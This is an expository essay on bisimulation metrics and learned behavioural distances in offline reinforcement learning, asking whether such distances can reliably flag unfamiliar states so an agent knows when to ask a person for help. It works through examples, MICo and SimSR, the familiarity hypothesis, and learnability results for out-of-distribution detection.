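# Judging novelty with a behavioural distance learned from the same limited data

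## Behavioural distances and how they are used to judge novelty

A behavioural distance measures how much two states of an environment differ in the rewards and futures they lead to, regardless of how similar the states look. It is used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act to collect reward. The idea grew out of bisimulation, a concept from the theory of concurrent programs that defines when two processes behave alike.

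Researchers have mostly used behavioural distances to shrink large state spaces and to compress camera images into short vectors. These distances can also help to judge novelty. An agent that learned from a fixed set of records will eventually meet a state that the records do not contain. If it can measure how far that state is from the nearest recorded one, it can act alone when the distance is small and ask a person for help when it is large. One weakness of this approach is that the distance is usually learned from the same records.

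### States, policies and recorded data

The standard model of the environment is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s,a) for taking action a in state s, and a probability distribution P(s,a) over the next state. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random.

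The discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) gives a reward n steps ahead a weight of γ^n. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead has a weight of about 0.35, and a reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted sum of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The value of a state under a policy, V^π(s), is the expected discounted sum of rewards from that state on. V*(s) is the highest value any policy can reach from that state.

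In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns a policy from a fixed set of recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, the reward and the next state, with no further interaction. In *Understanding and Addressing the Pitfalls of Bisimulation-based Representations in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zang, Li and colleagues (2023) assume that a single behaviour policy generated all the recorded trajectories. The support of this data-generating process is the set of states, or state-action pairs, that it can produce. A finite dataset covers only part of the support, so a state that the behaviour policy could reach may be missing from the records by chance.

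### The bisimulation metric

Strict bisimulation is an equivalence relation. Two states are bisimilar if every action gives the same reward in both and leads, with the same probabilities, to the same groups of bisimilar states. This definition is brittle. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012; first appeared in 2004) shows this with an example of four states and one action. If no state gives a reward, all four are bisimilar. If one of them gives a reward slightly above zero, it is no longer bisimilar to the others, and two of the others stay bisimilar only if they reach it with exactly the same probability, but probabilities estimated from data will practically never match exactly.

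Their answer was to replace the yes-or-no relation with a number. It combines the difference in immediate reward with a distance between the next-state distributions, and takes the worst case over actions. The original paper keeps rewards between 0 and 1 and gives the two parts weights that sum to at most 1, so no distance exceeds 1. Later work often uses the weights 1 and γ instead, as do Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*:

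d(s,t) = max over actions a of { |r(s,a) − r(t,a)| + γ · W(d)(P(s,a), P(t,a)) }

W is the Wasserstein distance, which Ferns and colleagues call the Kantorovich metric. Each distribution can be pictured as a heap of earth spread over the states. Moving a unit of earth from state x to state y takes d(x,y) units of work, and W is the least work needed to turn one heap into the other. If s always leads to x, while t leads to x or y with equal probability, half of the earth must move from x to y, so W is half of d(x,y).

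The definition is recursive because d appears on both sides. We can solve it by starting with a distance of zero between all states, substituting that into the right-hand side, and repeating with the result. Each round multiplies the remaining error by at most γ, so the estimates converge to a unique fixed point, the distance function that the update leaves unchanged. According to Tao and colleagues, the estimate after n rounds is too low by at most γ^n · R/(1 − γ), where R is the largest difference in reward.

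The fixed point d is symmetric, obeys the triangle inequality and gives every state distance 0 to itself. It is strictly a pseudometric, because distinct states also have distance 0 if they are bisimilar. It is useful for reinforcement learning mainly because it bounds the difference in optimal value between two states, |V*(s) − V*(t)| ≤ d(s,t), so states that are close under d have similar expected returns under optimal behaviour.

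### The on-policy version

The maximum over actions makes the metric pessimistic, because a single terrible action that no sensible agent would take can make the distance between two states large. Castro (2019), in *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, gives a case in which the best action is a in state s and b in state t. With a reward of K and γ = 0.9, both states have an optimal value of 10K, yet the distance between them is also 10K. In a minimal system with these numbers, each state loops back to itself, action a gives a reward of K in s and 0 in t, and action b does the reverse. An optimal agent does equally well in either state, but the distance is the largest possible because it is computed by comparing the same action in both states.

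Castro's remedy is to fix a policy and compare only what that policy does:

d^π(s,t) = |r^π(s) − r^π(t)| + γ · W(d^π)(P^π(s), P^π(t))

Here r^π(s) is the average reward in s under π, and P^π(s) is the distribution of the next state under π. This definition drops the maximum, so its guarantee, |V^π(s) − V^π(t)| ≤ d^π(s,t), covers only the chosen policy. In the looping system, a policy that takes a in s and b in t gives the two states a distance of 0.

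Averaging over a policy's actions can also hide differences between states. In *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe two states in which the policy chooses with equal probability between an action with reward 0 and an action with reward 1. The two states use different pairs of actions, but the average reward is one half in both and the on-policy distance is 0. They propose averaging the reward differences over pairs of actions instead of taking the difference between the average rewards, as the older formula does.

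### Four states worked through

Take four states, s1, s2, t1 and t2, with one action in each. States s1 and s2 both give reward 0; s1 leads to t1 and s2 leads to t2. State t1 repeats forever with reward 0, and t2 repeats forever with reward −1. Let γ = 0.9, and suppose for now that the whole system is known.

Every transition here is certain, and Castro proved that in this case the Wasserstein term reduces to the distance between the two next states. With one action there is also nothing to maximise over. Two updates remain:

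d(t1,t2) = |0 − (−1)| + 0.9 · d(t1,t2) = 1 + 0.9 · d(t1,t2)

d(s1,s2) = |0 − 0| + 0.9 · d(t1,t2) = 0.9 · d(t1,t2)

Starting from zero, the rounds run as follows.

| Round | d(t1,t2) | d(s1,s2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.71 | 1.71 |
| 10 | 6.51 | 5.51 |
| 50 | 9.95 | 8.95 |
| Limit | 10 | 9 |

After n rounds, d(t1,t2) equals 10 · (1 − 0.9^n). It falls short of its limit by 10 · 0.9^n, which is the worst case that the bound of Tao and colleagues allows. The limit also follows from the first equation, since x = 1 + 0.9x gives x = 10, and 0.9 · 10 = 9.

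After one round, the distance between s1 and s2 is still 0, because they give the same reward and the difference between their futures has not yet propagated back to them. Their final distance of 9 comes entirely from their successors. An agent that compared only immediate rewards would treat s1 and s2 as the same state, even though one has a value of 0 and the other a value of −9.

The remaining distances can be worked out the same way. States s1 and t1 have distance 0, because both earn nothing forever. States s2 and t2 have distance 1, because their rewards differ for one step and then coincide. The distance from s2 to t1 is 9, and the distance from s1 to t2 is 10.

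### Sampling and cosines: MICo and SimSR

Finding the cheapest way to move the earth is an optimisation problem in itself, and the exact metric needs it solved for every pair of states and every action, over and over. Castro, Kastner and colleagues (2021), in *MICo*, put the practical cost at roughly the fifth power of the number of states, times the number of actions. Their own distance drops the search for a cheapest plan. It draws the two next states independently and averages the distance between them:

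U(x,y) = |r^π(x) − r^π(y)| + γ · E[U(x',y')], with x' drawn from P^π(x) and y' from P^π(y)

The computation required falls to the fourth power of the number of states and does not depend on the number of actions. More usefully, an agent can now learn the distance from samples. It takes two recorded transitions, one from x to x' and one from y to y', and moves its estimate of U(x,y) slightly towards the observed reward difference plus γ times the current estimate of U(x',y'). Castro and colleagues prove that this converges when rewards depend only on the state, the step sizes shrink suitably and every pair of states keeps receiving updates. The last condition is hard to meet with a fixed dataset.

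They also prove that U is an ordinary value function for a process whose states are pairs. One copy of the agent starts in x and another in y, and the reward at each step is the gap between their expected rewards. The distance between x and y is the discounted sum of these gaps. For s1 and s2, the gap is 0 at the first step and 1 at every later step, so the distance is 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9.

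Under independent sampling, a state with random successors has a positive distance to itself, because two copies of it can move to different states. Castro and colleagues use a process with two states: x gives a reward of 1 and then stays or moves to y with equal probability, while y gives no reward and never leaves. With γ = 0.9, U(x,y) is about 1.82 and U(x,x) is about 1.06. This is a nuisance for judging novelty, because an agent that meets an exact copy of the recorded state x would find it 1.06 away from the record. Subtracting half of each state's self-distance fixes this, but the distance between x and y then drops to about 1.29. The true difference in value is about 1.8, so the corrected distance is no longer guaranteed to be at least as large as the difference in value. On randomly generated processes, Castro and colleagues found that it still exceeded that difference on average.

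Zang, Li and Wang (2021), in *SimSR*, keep the sampled update and change what it acts on. An encoder φ, a network that maps each state to a vector, comes first, and the distance between two states is the cosine distance between their vectors:

D(x,y) = 1 − cos(φ(x), φ(y))

The distance depends only on the angle between the vectors, so long vectors cannot dominate it, and every state has distance 0 to itself. The authors wanted this property to guard against collapse, in which states that differ in important ways get nearly the same vector.

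The cosine distance has two limitations. First, it never exceeds 2, so no encoder can place t1 and t2 at a distance of 10. Dividing all rewards by ten brings the example within range, with distances of 1 and 0.9. The weights 1 − γ and γ, which Ferns and colleagues suggest as a natural choice, would also bring it within range. Zang and colleagues argued in 2023 that bounded distances need such scaling. Second, a cosine distance cannot reproduce positive self-distances. The SimSR update has the same fixed point as MICo's, according to its authors, but that fixed point contains positive self-distances when transitions are random. A SimSR encoder can therefore match the fixed point exactly only where the policy's transitions are deterministic, and approximately where they are nearly deterministic.

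### Training an encoder to reproduce the distances

A table of distances is out of the question when the states are camera images. The usual approach is to train the encoder so that simple distances between vectors stand in for behavioural distances between states. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, do this with the sum of absolute differences between the coordinates. One training step goes like this:

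1. Draw two transitions from the data and encode their states.
2. Measure the distance between the two vectors.
3. Compute a target: the difference in reward plus γ times the distance between the predicted next vectors.
4. Adjust the encoder to reduce the squared gap between the distance and the target.

The method trains a second network, a dynamics model, alongside the encoder to predict the next vectors. Its predictions are Gaussian distributions, for which a slightly different version of the Wasserstein distance above has a closed-form formula. MICo needs no dynamics model because it encodes the recorded next states with an older copy of the network and uses the resulting vectors in the target.

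In the four-state example, a single coordinate is enough, with s1 and t1 at 0, s2 at 9 and t2 at 10. The difference between s1 and s2 is 9, which matches the target of 0 + 0.9 · 10 = 9. The difference between s2 and t2 is 1, which matches the target of 1 + 0.9 · 0 = 1. All the other pairs match their targets too, so the training error is zero.

The network's training target consists of one observed reward difference and the network's own current estimate of the distance between the next states. No true distance is used at any point, and the hope is that the estimates converge to the fixed point, as they do in the table above.

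Behavioural distances have a decent but mixed record as a way of learning useful features. Castro and colleagues added the MICo loss to five different agents and improved all of them across 60 Atari games. The loss also improved a standard agent on simulated control tasks, but the method of Zhang, McAllister and colleagues matched that standard agent only after MICo's loss replaced its own. All of these agents kept gathering new experience while they trained, and the experiments measured how much reward they collected, not whether the resulting distances pick out unfamiliar states.

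### The novelty score and the decision to ask

Comparing pixels is a poor way to judge whether an image is new. Zhang and colleagues point out that most of what a self-driving car's camera records, such as the shapes of clouds and the architecture along the road, has no bearing on driving. A change in the weather alters almost every pixel but may not change what the car should do, so an agent using pixel distance would ask for help on every overcast day. Pixel distance can also miss important changes, such as a traffic light turning from green to red, which alters only a few pixels. Physical distance can mislead too. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pseudometric Learning*, Dadashi, Rezaeifar and colleagues (2021) give the example of two spots in a maze that are side by side but separated by a wall, so the walk between them is long.

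A behavioural distance removes the clouds by definition, as long as they affect neither rewards nor anything that later affects rewards. Two views that differ only in their clouds are bisimilar, so the fixed point puts them at distance 0. Zhang and colleagues replaced the plain backgrounds of simulated robot tasks with moving shapes and natural video, and their agent performed much better than agents trained to reconstruct the image. The distance, or some other mechanism, is needed to force out irrelevant detail. Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, note that an encoder that keeps everything, including the clouds, can still predict rewards and futures well. Their method removes the clouds with a channel of limited capacity instead of a distance.

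Given a distance, the novelty score of a state s is its distance to the nearest state in the dataset D:

n(s) = min over recorded states ŝ in D of d(s,ŝ)

Dadashi and colleagues define the same quantity for state-action pairs and turn it into a bonus that keeps a learned policy near its data. A high distance makes the policy less likely to choose an action, but it doesn't trigger a request for help. An agent that asks for help needs a threshold ε. It acts alone if n(s) ≤ ε, and stops and asks if n(s) > ε. Ferns and colleagues used a similar rule to group states, opening a new cluster whenever a state was further than ε from the starting state of every existing cluster.

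Suppose the dataset contains only s1 and t1, and the agent meets s2 and knows the true distances. Both recorded states are 9 away, so n(s2) = 9. With ε = 2, the agent asks for help, which is correct because nothing in its records resembles an endless run of −1. With a threshold of 9 or more, it would have carried on without asking. Missed novelty, where an unfamiliar state receives a low score, leaves the agent acting alone when it should not, while a high score for a familiar state only leads to an unnecessary question.

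Adding t2 to the dataset lowers the score of s2 to 1, so the agent acts alone even though it is heading for the worst outcome in the system. This is the correct result for a novelty score, because a low score means that the dataset contains a state with a similar future, whether that future is good or bad.

With the true bisimulation metric, the threshold limits the loss from reusing a recorded state's best action. Suppose s lies within ε of a recorded state ŝ. Because the metric takes the maximum over actions, the return from taking any given action and then playing optimally differs by at most ε between the two states. Their optimal values also differ by at most ε. So if the agent takes in s the action that is best in ŝ, and plays optimally afterwards, it loses at most 2ε.

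The on-policy distances, including MICo and SimSR, give no such assurance about copied actions. In the looping system with actions a and b, the two states have an on-policy distance of 0 under the policy that does well in both, yet an agent that copies a from s into t earns nothing. In the offline setting, the distance is normally computed for the behaviour policy because the data come from that policy. A low score then means that the behaviour policy would do about as well in the new state as in the recorded one. It doesn't guarantee the same for a different policy that the agent has learned and will use.

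## The circularity argument and the objections to it

The guarantee of losing at most 2ε holds for an agent that knows the true distances. An agent with nothing but a dataset has to learn them, and it needs them most for states that the dataset does not contain. The case against trusting a learned distance there has four premises:

1. Training constrains the distance only on pairs of states drawn from the dataset.
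2. A novelty judgement compares a recorded state with one that may lie outside the dataset.
3. Nothing in the loss fixes the encoder's output for a state outside the dataset.
4. Held-out data from the same source cannot reveal a wrong output there.

If all four hold, the training data give no reason to expect the novelty score to be right for the very states it is supposed to pick out. The score may still be right, because an encoder can place a new state correctly without that support.

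### An unseen state with a score of zero

Suppose the dataset in the four-state example now contains all four states. As before, the encoder puts s1 and t1 at 0, s2 at 9 and t2 at 10, with no training error. Now suppose there is a fifth state, u, outside the dataset, which loops back to itself forever with a reward of −5. With γ = 0.9, its true distance is 40 to t2, 41 to s2, and 50 to both s1 and t1. Its novelty score should therefore be 40.

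Two encoders can place all four recorded states at the same positions but place u differently. Encoder A puts u at 50, which makes every distance correct. Encoder B puts u at 0, on top of s1, so u gets a novelty score of 0. No training step encodes u, so both encoders have zero training error. With encoder B, the agent acts alone in a state worth −50 because it cannot tell that state from one worth 0.

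Training gives the agent no correct distance to u. With even one, the agent could use the triangle inequality to check the encoders. For example, if u is 40 from t2, and t2 is 10 from s1, then u is at least 30 from s1, which would show that encoder B is wrong. Holding back a tenth of the records as a test doesn't help either. If the behaviour policy never reaches u, no held-out record contains it, and both encoders do equally well on the test.

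### What kind of circularity this is

A low score is good evidence that a state u is familiar only if the learned distance is accurate at u. The usual reason to trust a learned function at some input is that its training data included similar inputs, but the agent was using the score to find out whether that is true of u. The evidence that u is familiar and the evidence that the distance is accurate there therefore depend on each other. This is not circular in the logician's sense, in which an argument assumes its own conclusion, because no step of the training assumes that u is familiar.

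This differs from ordinary sampling error, which shrinks as the dataset grows. If the behaviour policy reached u once in every thousand transitions on average, 1,000 further independent transitions would have about a 63% chance of including it, and 5,000 would have a more than 99% chance. But if the policy never reaches u, no number of further transitions from that policy will include it.

A better threshold would not help either. Under encoder B, u and every recorded state score 0, so any threshold that stops the agent in u also stops it everywhere else. Choosing a threshold is a separate problem, and Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025) point out in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* that it takes at least implicit foreknowledge of the anomalies that can occur. Their detector needs no hand-set threshold. It compares a learned environment model's predictions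 with what the agent then observes, and they report an advantage over earlier detectors in grid worlds, Atari games and simulated control tasks. This method partly escapes the circularity because the new observation provides evidence that was not in the training data. However, a change in what actions do may become apparent only after several actions, which is late for an agent that has to decide beforehand whether to ask for help.

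### Objections about the data

One objection to premise 1 is that training affects the distance everywhere. All states share the same network weights, so an update on two recorded states also moves the vector of u. This is true, but no term in the loss measures where u ends up. The number of pairs can also make the data seem more plentiful than they are, since a thousand recorded states form 499,500 pairs without adding any new states.

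A better objection is that many encoders also learn from other data, for example by pretraining on a large collection of images. Premise 1 is then false as stated, and the argument is weaker the more the extra data resemble what the agent will meet.

Premise 2 matters in practice even if an agent sticks closely to recorded behaviour and so rarely meets an unfamiliar state. That rarity mostly makes the fault harder to notice. If one state in a hundred is unfamiliar, a score can be wrong about every unfamiliar state and still be right 99% of the time.

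One objection to premise 4 is that statisticians routinely use data from the familiar source to test for novelty. *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* (2026) defines the problem as deciding whether P = Q, given a reference dataset from a distribution P and a new observation from a distribution Q. A standard conformal test ranks the new observation's score among the scores of held-out reference points. If the observation comes from P, every rank is equally likely. An agent that asks for help whenever the score is in the top 5% will therefore raise a false alarm on about 5% of observations from P, even if the score is bad at detecting novelty.

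This guarantee holds, but it covers only false alarms. Under encoder B, u has the lowest possible score, so the test would never flag it. Held-out data can set the threshold, but it does not show whether the score misses novelty.

One can also hold out a whole category of states instead of a random sample, which tests the encoder on something it has never seen. The image-recognition experiments below work this way. But this test covers only the kinds of novelty that somebody thought to hold out.

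### Smooth generalisation and the familiarity hypothesis

I think the most serious objection is to premise 3.

The loss does not determine the vector of u, but the network's architecture and the training procedure do. Networks often generalise smoothly, giving similar vectors to similar inputs, so perhaps no ordinary training run would produce encoder B, even though it fits the data.

Smoothness helps less than one might hope, because it limits distances from the wrong side. An encoder φ is smooth in the relevant sense if, for some constant L,

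|φ(x) − φ(y)| ≤ L · ‖x − y‖

for all inputs x and y. This puts an upper limit on the distance between two vectors. Preventing missed novelty takes a lower limit, so that states with different futures stay apart. An encoder that maps every state to the same point is perfectly smooth. And where a few pixels matter a great deal, as with a traffic light, smoothness pushes the novelty score down.

So whether encoders keep new inputs apart from familiar ones is an empirical question, and most of the evidence comes from image recognition. In *Metric Learning for Novelty and Anomaly Detection*, Masana, Ruiz and colleagues (2018) trained a small network on the handwritten digits 2, 6 and 7, so that images of the same digit lay close together and images of different digits lay apart. Photographs and random noise landed well away from the three clusters, but the unseen digits 5, 9 and 1 landed too close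 to them. The network kept unfamiliar images further away when it was trained on extra data, with 0, 3, 4 and 8 as examples of what did not belong. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls the problem with subtle novelty the "familiarity trap", in which a classifier confidently mistakes new categories for the known ones they resemble.

In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) propose that when detectors of new categories based on an image classifier's highest score succeed, they do so mainly because familiar features are absent, rather than because they detect new ones. The classifier computes a score, called a logit, for each known category by adding up weighted feature activations. A new object activates fewer of the learned features, so even its highest logit is low.

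As evidence, they first counted active features in a network trained on six of the ten categories in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Images of the known categories activated about ten features above a set level, while images of the other four activated about six. In a second experiment, they blurred the main object in each photograph to find out which features depended on it. Across 857 images of unseen categories, features that normally respond to the object and raise the logit accounted for virtually all the variation in the novelty scores. In the image with the strongest novelty signal, weaker activation of these features lowered the logit by 6.2, and all the other groups of features together lowered it by 1.3.

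The hypothesis also predicts that the highest logit will detect novelty better than a distance computed over all the features. Dietterich and Guyer compared the highest logit with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's feature vector is from the mean of the nearest known category, allowing for how much each feature varies. The results below are AUC values. An AUC is the probability that a random new image is scored as more novel than a random familiar one, with ties counting half, so guessing gives 0.5.

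| Images | Known / new categories | Highest logit | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6 / 4 | 0.883 | 0.597 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 / 10 | 0.757 | 0.540 |
| ImageNette | 6 / 4 | 0.814 | 0.454 |
| ImageNet-1K, easy | 1,000 / 1,000 | 0.818 | 0.635 |
| ImageNet-1K, hard | 1,000 / 1,000 | 0.732 | 0.515 |

Two further predictions held up. The first was that hiding familiar features should make known objects look new, and blurring the known objects cut the AUC from 0.67 to 0.54. The second was that training on more categories should produce more informative features, and adding 80 categories to the ten known ones in CIFAR-100 raised the AUC of the highest logit from 0.757 to 0.886. The Mahalanobis distance still reached only 0.588.

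These results count against a strong reading of premise 3. A network trained only on familiar images does not respond to new ones arbitrarily, and its outputs can help detect them. But the useful signal was in the logits. A novelty score is a distance between feature vectors, and the feature-vector distance tested here often performed close to chance. The comparison is imperfect because the Mahalanobis distance uses category means, while the novelty score uses the nearest recorded state. The networks were also all trained to name objects, not to predict rewards and futures.

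The hypothesis also suggests that an unseen state would get the same vector as s1 if it looked like s1 plus one thing for which the encoder has no feature. Dietterich and Guyer similarly expect a detector to miss a new object next to a familiar one, because the familiar object activates all the usual features. Weak activation might not produce a high novelty score either. The four-state encoder maps s1 and t1 to 0, so it could also map a new state that activates nothing to 0. A cosine distance such as SimSR's ignores the length of the vectors, although short vectors are one of the clearest signs of new images in these experiments.

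Dietterich and Guyer conclude that this reliance on familiarity appears to be inherent in learning features from data that lacks the new categories. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026) still relies on their work in treating logits as measures of familiarity, but it applies the hypothesis without testing it again.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) go further in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, arguing that feature-based detectors wrongly equate a large distance in feature space with novelty, and that larger models and more data do not remove the resulting errors. This criticism applies only partly to behavioural distances, because a large difference between two states' rewards and futures is the kind of difference that matters for the agent's task. It still casts doubt on whether a large distance between learned vectors reflects such a difference.

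### What learning theory allows

Computer scientists study a general version of the problem called out-of-distribution detection, which means telling inputs from the training distribution apart from inputs from some other distribution. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked when an algorithm given only inputs from the training distribution can learn to do this. They call the task learnable if, as the training data grows, some algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest error its class of decision rules allows, at a single rate for every combination of distributions under consideration.

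Without restrictions on the distributions, the task is not learnable for any non-trivial class of rules, because the familiar and unfamiliar distributions can overlap. When both can produce a given input, the best rule accepts it if unfamiliar inputs are rare and flags it if they are common, but the training data look the same in both cases.

Ruling out overlap is not enough. Fang and colleagues prove that the task remains unlearnable under three conditions:

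- For every input, the class contains at least one rule that flags it.
- There is no finite limit on how many inputs a rule can accept as familiar.
- The class has a finite VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that its rules can divide in every possible way.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs is harder than ordinary classification, for which a finite VC dimension is normally enough to ensure learnability. For fully connected networks with a suitable architecture, detection has been shown to be learnable when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. In a small finite system, the agent can eventually list every familiar state and flag the rest. This is impractical with cameras, because a greyscale image of 64 by 64 pixels with 256 shades has about 10^9864 possible versions.

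Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, prove similar impossibility results for AUC. AUC involves no threshold, so the difficulty is not just in choosing one.

Other results are positive, including one about the nearest-neighbour rule behind the novelty score. Fang and colleagues (2022) state that nearest-neighbour detection approaches the best possible error if a gap of more than some τ > 0 separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs, the input space is closed and bounded, and the familiar inputs are themselves learnable.

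Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, tried to reconcile these pessimistic theorems with the decent performance of detectors in practice. They relaxed the definition of learnability so that the amount of data needed may depend on the distributions. Even then, a lack of overlap between the distributions does not guarantee learnability. Any finite sample is compatible with infinitely many pairs of distributions, and a rule cautious enough for all of them must reject many familiar inputs. If a share α of inputs is unfamiliar, every rule has an expected error of at least α(1 − α) in some cases. For α = 0.1 that is 9%, hardly better than the 10% from calling every input familiar. The same line of work disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues about when detection is learnable.

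A gap makes the task learnable in the relaxed sense if its size τ is known in advance. The rule is to accept any input within τ of a recorded one. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as the data grow. Garov and Chaudhuri obtain similar results when the distributions do not overlap and one has a sufficiently smooth density, with the degree of smoothness known in advance. They suggest that detectors may do well in practice because real data and benchmarks have properties like these.

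For a learned distance, the gap has to exist between the encoder's vectors. In the five-state example, the true distance from u to its nearest recorded state is 40, so a threshold of 2 would separate them. Encoder A preserves that gap and encoder B removes it, yet both fit the dataset. The positive theorems therefore help an agent only if there is some reason beyond the dataset to believe that its encoder keeps unfamiliar states apart from recorded ones.

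The negative theorems show only that no algorithm succeeds in every case, not that a particular learned distance fails in a particular environment. They also define unfamiliar inputs by where they come from, so a state that looks new but has the same future as a recorded one may count as unfamiliar. A behavioural distance should rate that state as familiar.

### Density models, ensembles and fixed distances

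A critic might object that this argument would leave an agent with no novelty detector it could trust, because the others also learn from the recorded data. All of them do depend on that data, but the dependence affects some methods more than others.

A density model estimates how probable a state is under the data and treats improbable states as new. Probabilities must sum to one, so raising them for recorded states lowers them elsewhere. Training therefore limits the total probability of the unseen states, while the loss for a behavioural distance does not constrain unseen states as a group. But training a density model doesn't determine which unseen states get a low probability, and Li and colleagues conclude that density estimators have fundamental limitations. Garov and Chaudhuri note that density estimators often do worse than detectors based on classifiers.

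A density model also has an advantage because it scores the current image, which the agent has observed. A behavioural distance depends on the new state's rewards and successors, which the agent has not observed, so the encoder has to predict them from appearance. This makes the circularity worse for behavioural distances than for detectors of visual novelty.

An ensemble consists of several networks, usually trained from different random starting points, and treats disagreement between them as a sign of novelty. This directly answers premise 3, because disagreement can show what the data leave undetermined. An ensemble containing encoders A and B would give u scores of 40 and 0, and the agent would have good reason to ask for help. But if every network gives u a score of 0, the agent carries on without asking. Dietterich and Guyer expect only modest gains from modelling uncertainty over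 the same familiarity-based features, and think that ensembles would have to explore different representations to do much better.

A fixed distance, such as the difference between pixels, avoids the dependence because nobody fits it to the dataset. It would give u and s1 a distance of zero only if the two images were identical. It may measure the wrong thing, as pixel distance does with clouds and traffic lights, but those mistakes are easier to find in advance. An engineer can, for example, compute the pixel distance between a green light and a red one before the car is driven.

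## Why missing transitions leave distances wrong at zero training error

Encoders A and B disagreed only about a state that no record contained. Missing data can also make the distances between recorded states wrong, even when the training error is zero. Zang and colleagues concluded this while trying to explain why behavioural distances tend to help agents that keep exploring but do badly when learned from a fixed dataset.

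### Good results online, poor results offline

Most of the successes come from agents that gather new experience while they train. Besides games and control tasks, Zang and colleagues list work on reaching set goals, on exploration and on learning several tasks at once, almost all of it online.

In *Representation Matters*, Yang and Nachum (2021) tested about ten objectives for training an encoder offline, including the bisimulation method of Zhang, McAllister and colleagues. The datasets were recordings of four simulated robots controlled by policies that ranged from mediocre to expert. They trained an encoder with each objective on each dataset for 200,000 steps, then froze it and trained a policy on its output for a million steps. The policy learned by imitating a small number of expert runs, by offline reinforcement learning on the same dataset, or by online reinforcement learning with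 one sensor reading blanked out. Each of these three settings had 16 combinations of data and task, with five random seeds per combination, for a total of 240 runs per objective.

On average, pretraining improved imitation by a factor of 1.5, offline learning by a factor of 2.5 and online learning by 15%. The best objectives trained the encoder to predict one part of a short recording from the rest. Bisimulation and DeepMDP, a related method that predicts the encoder's own vector for the next state, did poorly even after extensive tuning. Yang and Nachum found this surprising, because much of the theory of state abstraction rests on predicting future representations.

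Even their online setting used an encoder trained on recorded data and then frozen. The weakness therefore seems to come from learning the encoder from a dataset, however the policy is trained afterwards. But as in the MICo experiments, the scores measure collected reward, so they are only indirect evidence of whether the distances were accurate.

Zang and colleagues also cite *Learning Pseudometric-based Action Representations for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) as evidence of poor offline results. That paper concerns distances between actions rather than states. In recommender and dialogue systems, an agent chooses among many discrete actions, and existing methods badly estimate the value of many actions missing from the data. Gu and colleagues report gains from their own pseudometric, so their paper is hardly evidence that behavioural distances fail offline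 in general.

### Residual and error

Zang and colleagues explain the offline failures by separating two gaps that are easy to confuse. Let G be the learned distance and G* the fixed point. Let FG be the result of applying MICo's update once to G. Then:

bisimulation residual: ε(x,y) = G(x,y) − FG(x,y)

bisimulation error: Δ(x,y) = G(x,y) − G*(x,y)

Zang and colleagues mostly work with the absolute values of the residual and the error, but the signs help show how the two are related. Anyone with a dataset can estimate the residual on recorded pairs, but computing the error requires the fixed point, which normally requires full knowledge of the environment.

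Castro and colleagues had already proved that the MICo distance is an ordinary value function for a process whose states are pairs, so Zang and colleagues can draw on research on policy evaluation, the task of estimating the value of a given policy. Their main source is *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, in which Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) studied the same two gaps for value functions. In that paper, the residual is called the Bellman error, and the gap to the true value function is called the value error.

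The fixed point satisfies G* = FG*. Subtracting this from the definition of the residual gives

ε(x,y) = Δ(x,y) − γ · E[Δ(x',y')]

where x' and y' are the next states. Moving the last term to the other side gives the error at (x,y) as its residual plus γ times the expected error at the next pair. We can then replace the error at the next pair in the same way, and so on:

Δ(x,y) = E[ε(x,y) + γ · ε(x',y') + γ² · ε(x'',y'') + …]

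So the error of a pair is the discounted sum of the residuals along its future. The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1 − γ), which gives the bound

|Δ(x,y)| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) · (average of |ε| over the pair's future, with early steps weighted most)

Zang and colleagues average the residuals over the stationary distribution, the long-run share of time the policy spends in each pair of states, but the resulting bound fails for some pairs. In the four-state example, suppose the learned distance is correct except that it puts s1 and s2 at 0 instead of 9. The policy spends no long-run time in s1 or s2, and the residuals among t1 and t2 are all zero, so the bound would be 0 when the error is 9. Fujimoto and colleagues instead average over the discounted future from the starting pair. With γ = 0.9, that pair has a weight of 0.1 and a residual of 9, so the bound is 0.1 · 9 · 10 = 9, which equals the error.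 The mistake in the first version does not affect the rest of the argument.

If the residual is zero at every pair in the future of (x,y), the error at (x,y) is also zero. But a small residual does not guarantee a small error. With γ = 0.99, an average residual of 0.01 allows an error of 1, because errors in the same direction largely cancel between a pair and its successor. For example, with γ = 0.9, suppose G gives t1 and t2 a distance of 11 instead of 10, and s1 and s2 a distance of 9.9 instead of 9. The residual is 11 − (1 + 0.9 · 11) = 0.1 for the t states and 0 for the s states, although the errors are 1 and 0.9.

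Fujimoto and colleagues saw this cancellation in practice. They trained value functions by several methods on all 1,000 transitions from a single complete run of a simulated robot. For γ = 0.99, the average value error can in theory be anywhere from about half to 100 times the average Bellman error, and their value functions came close to both extremes.

### Two environments with the same records

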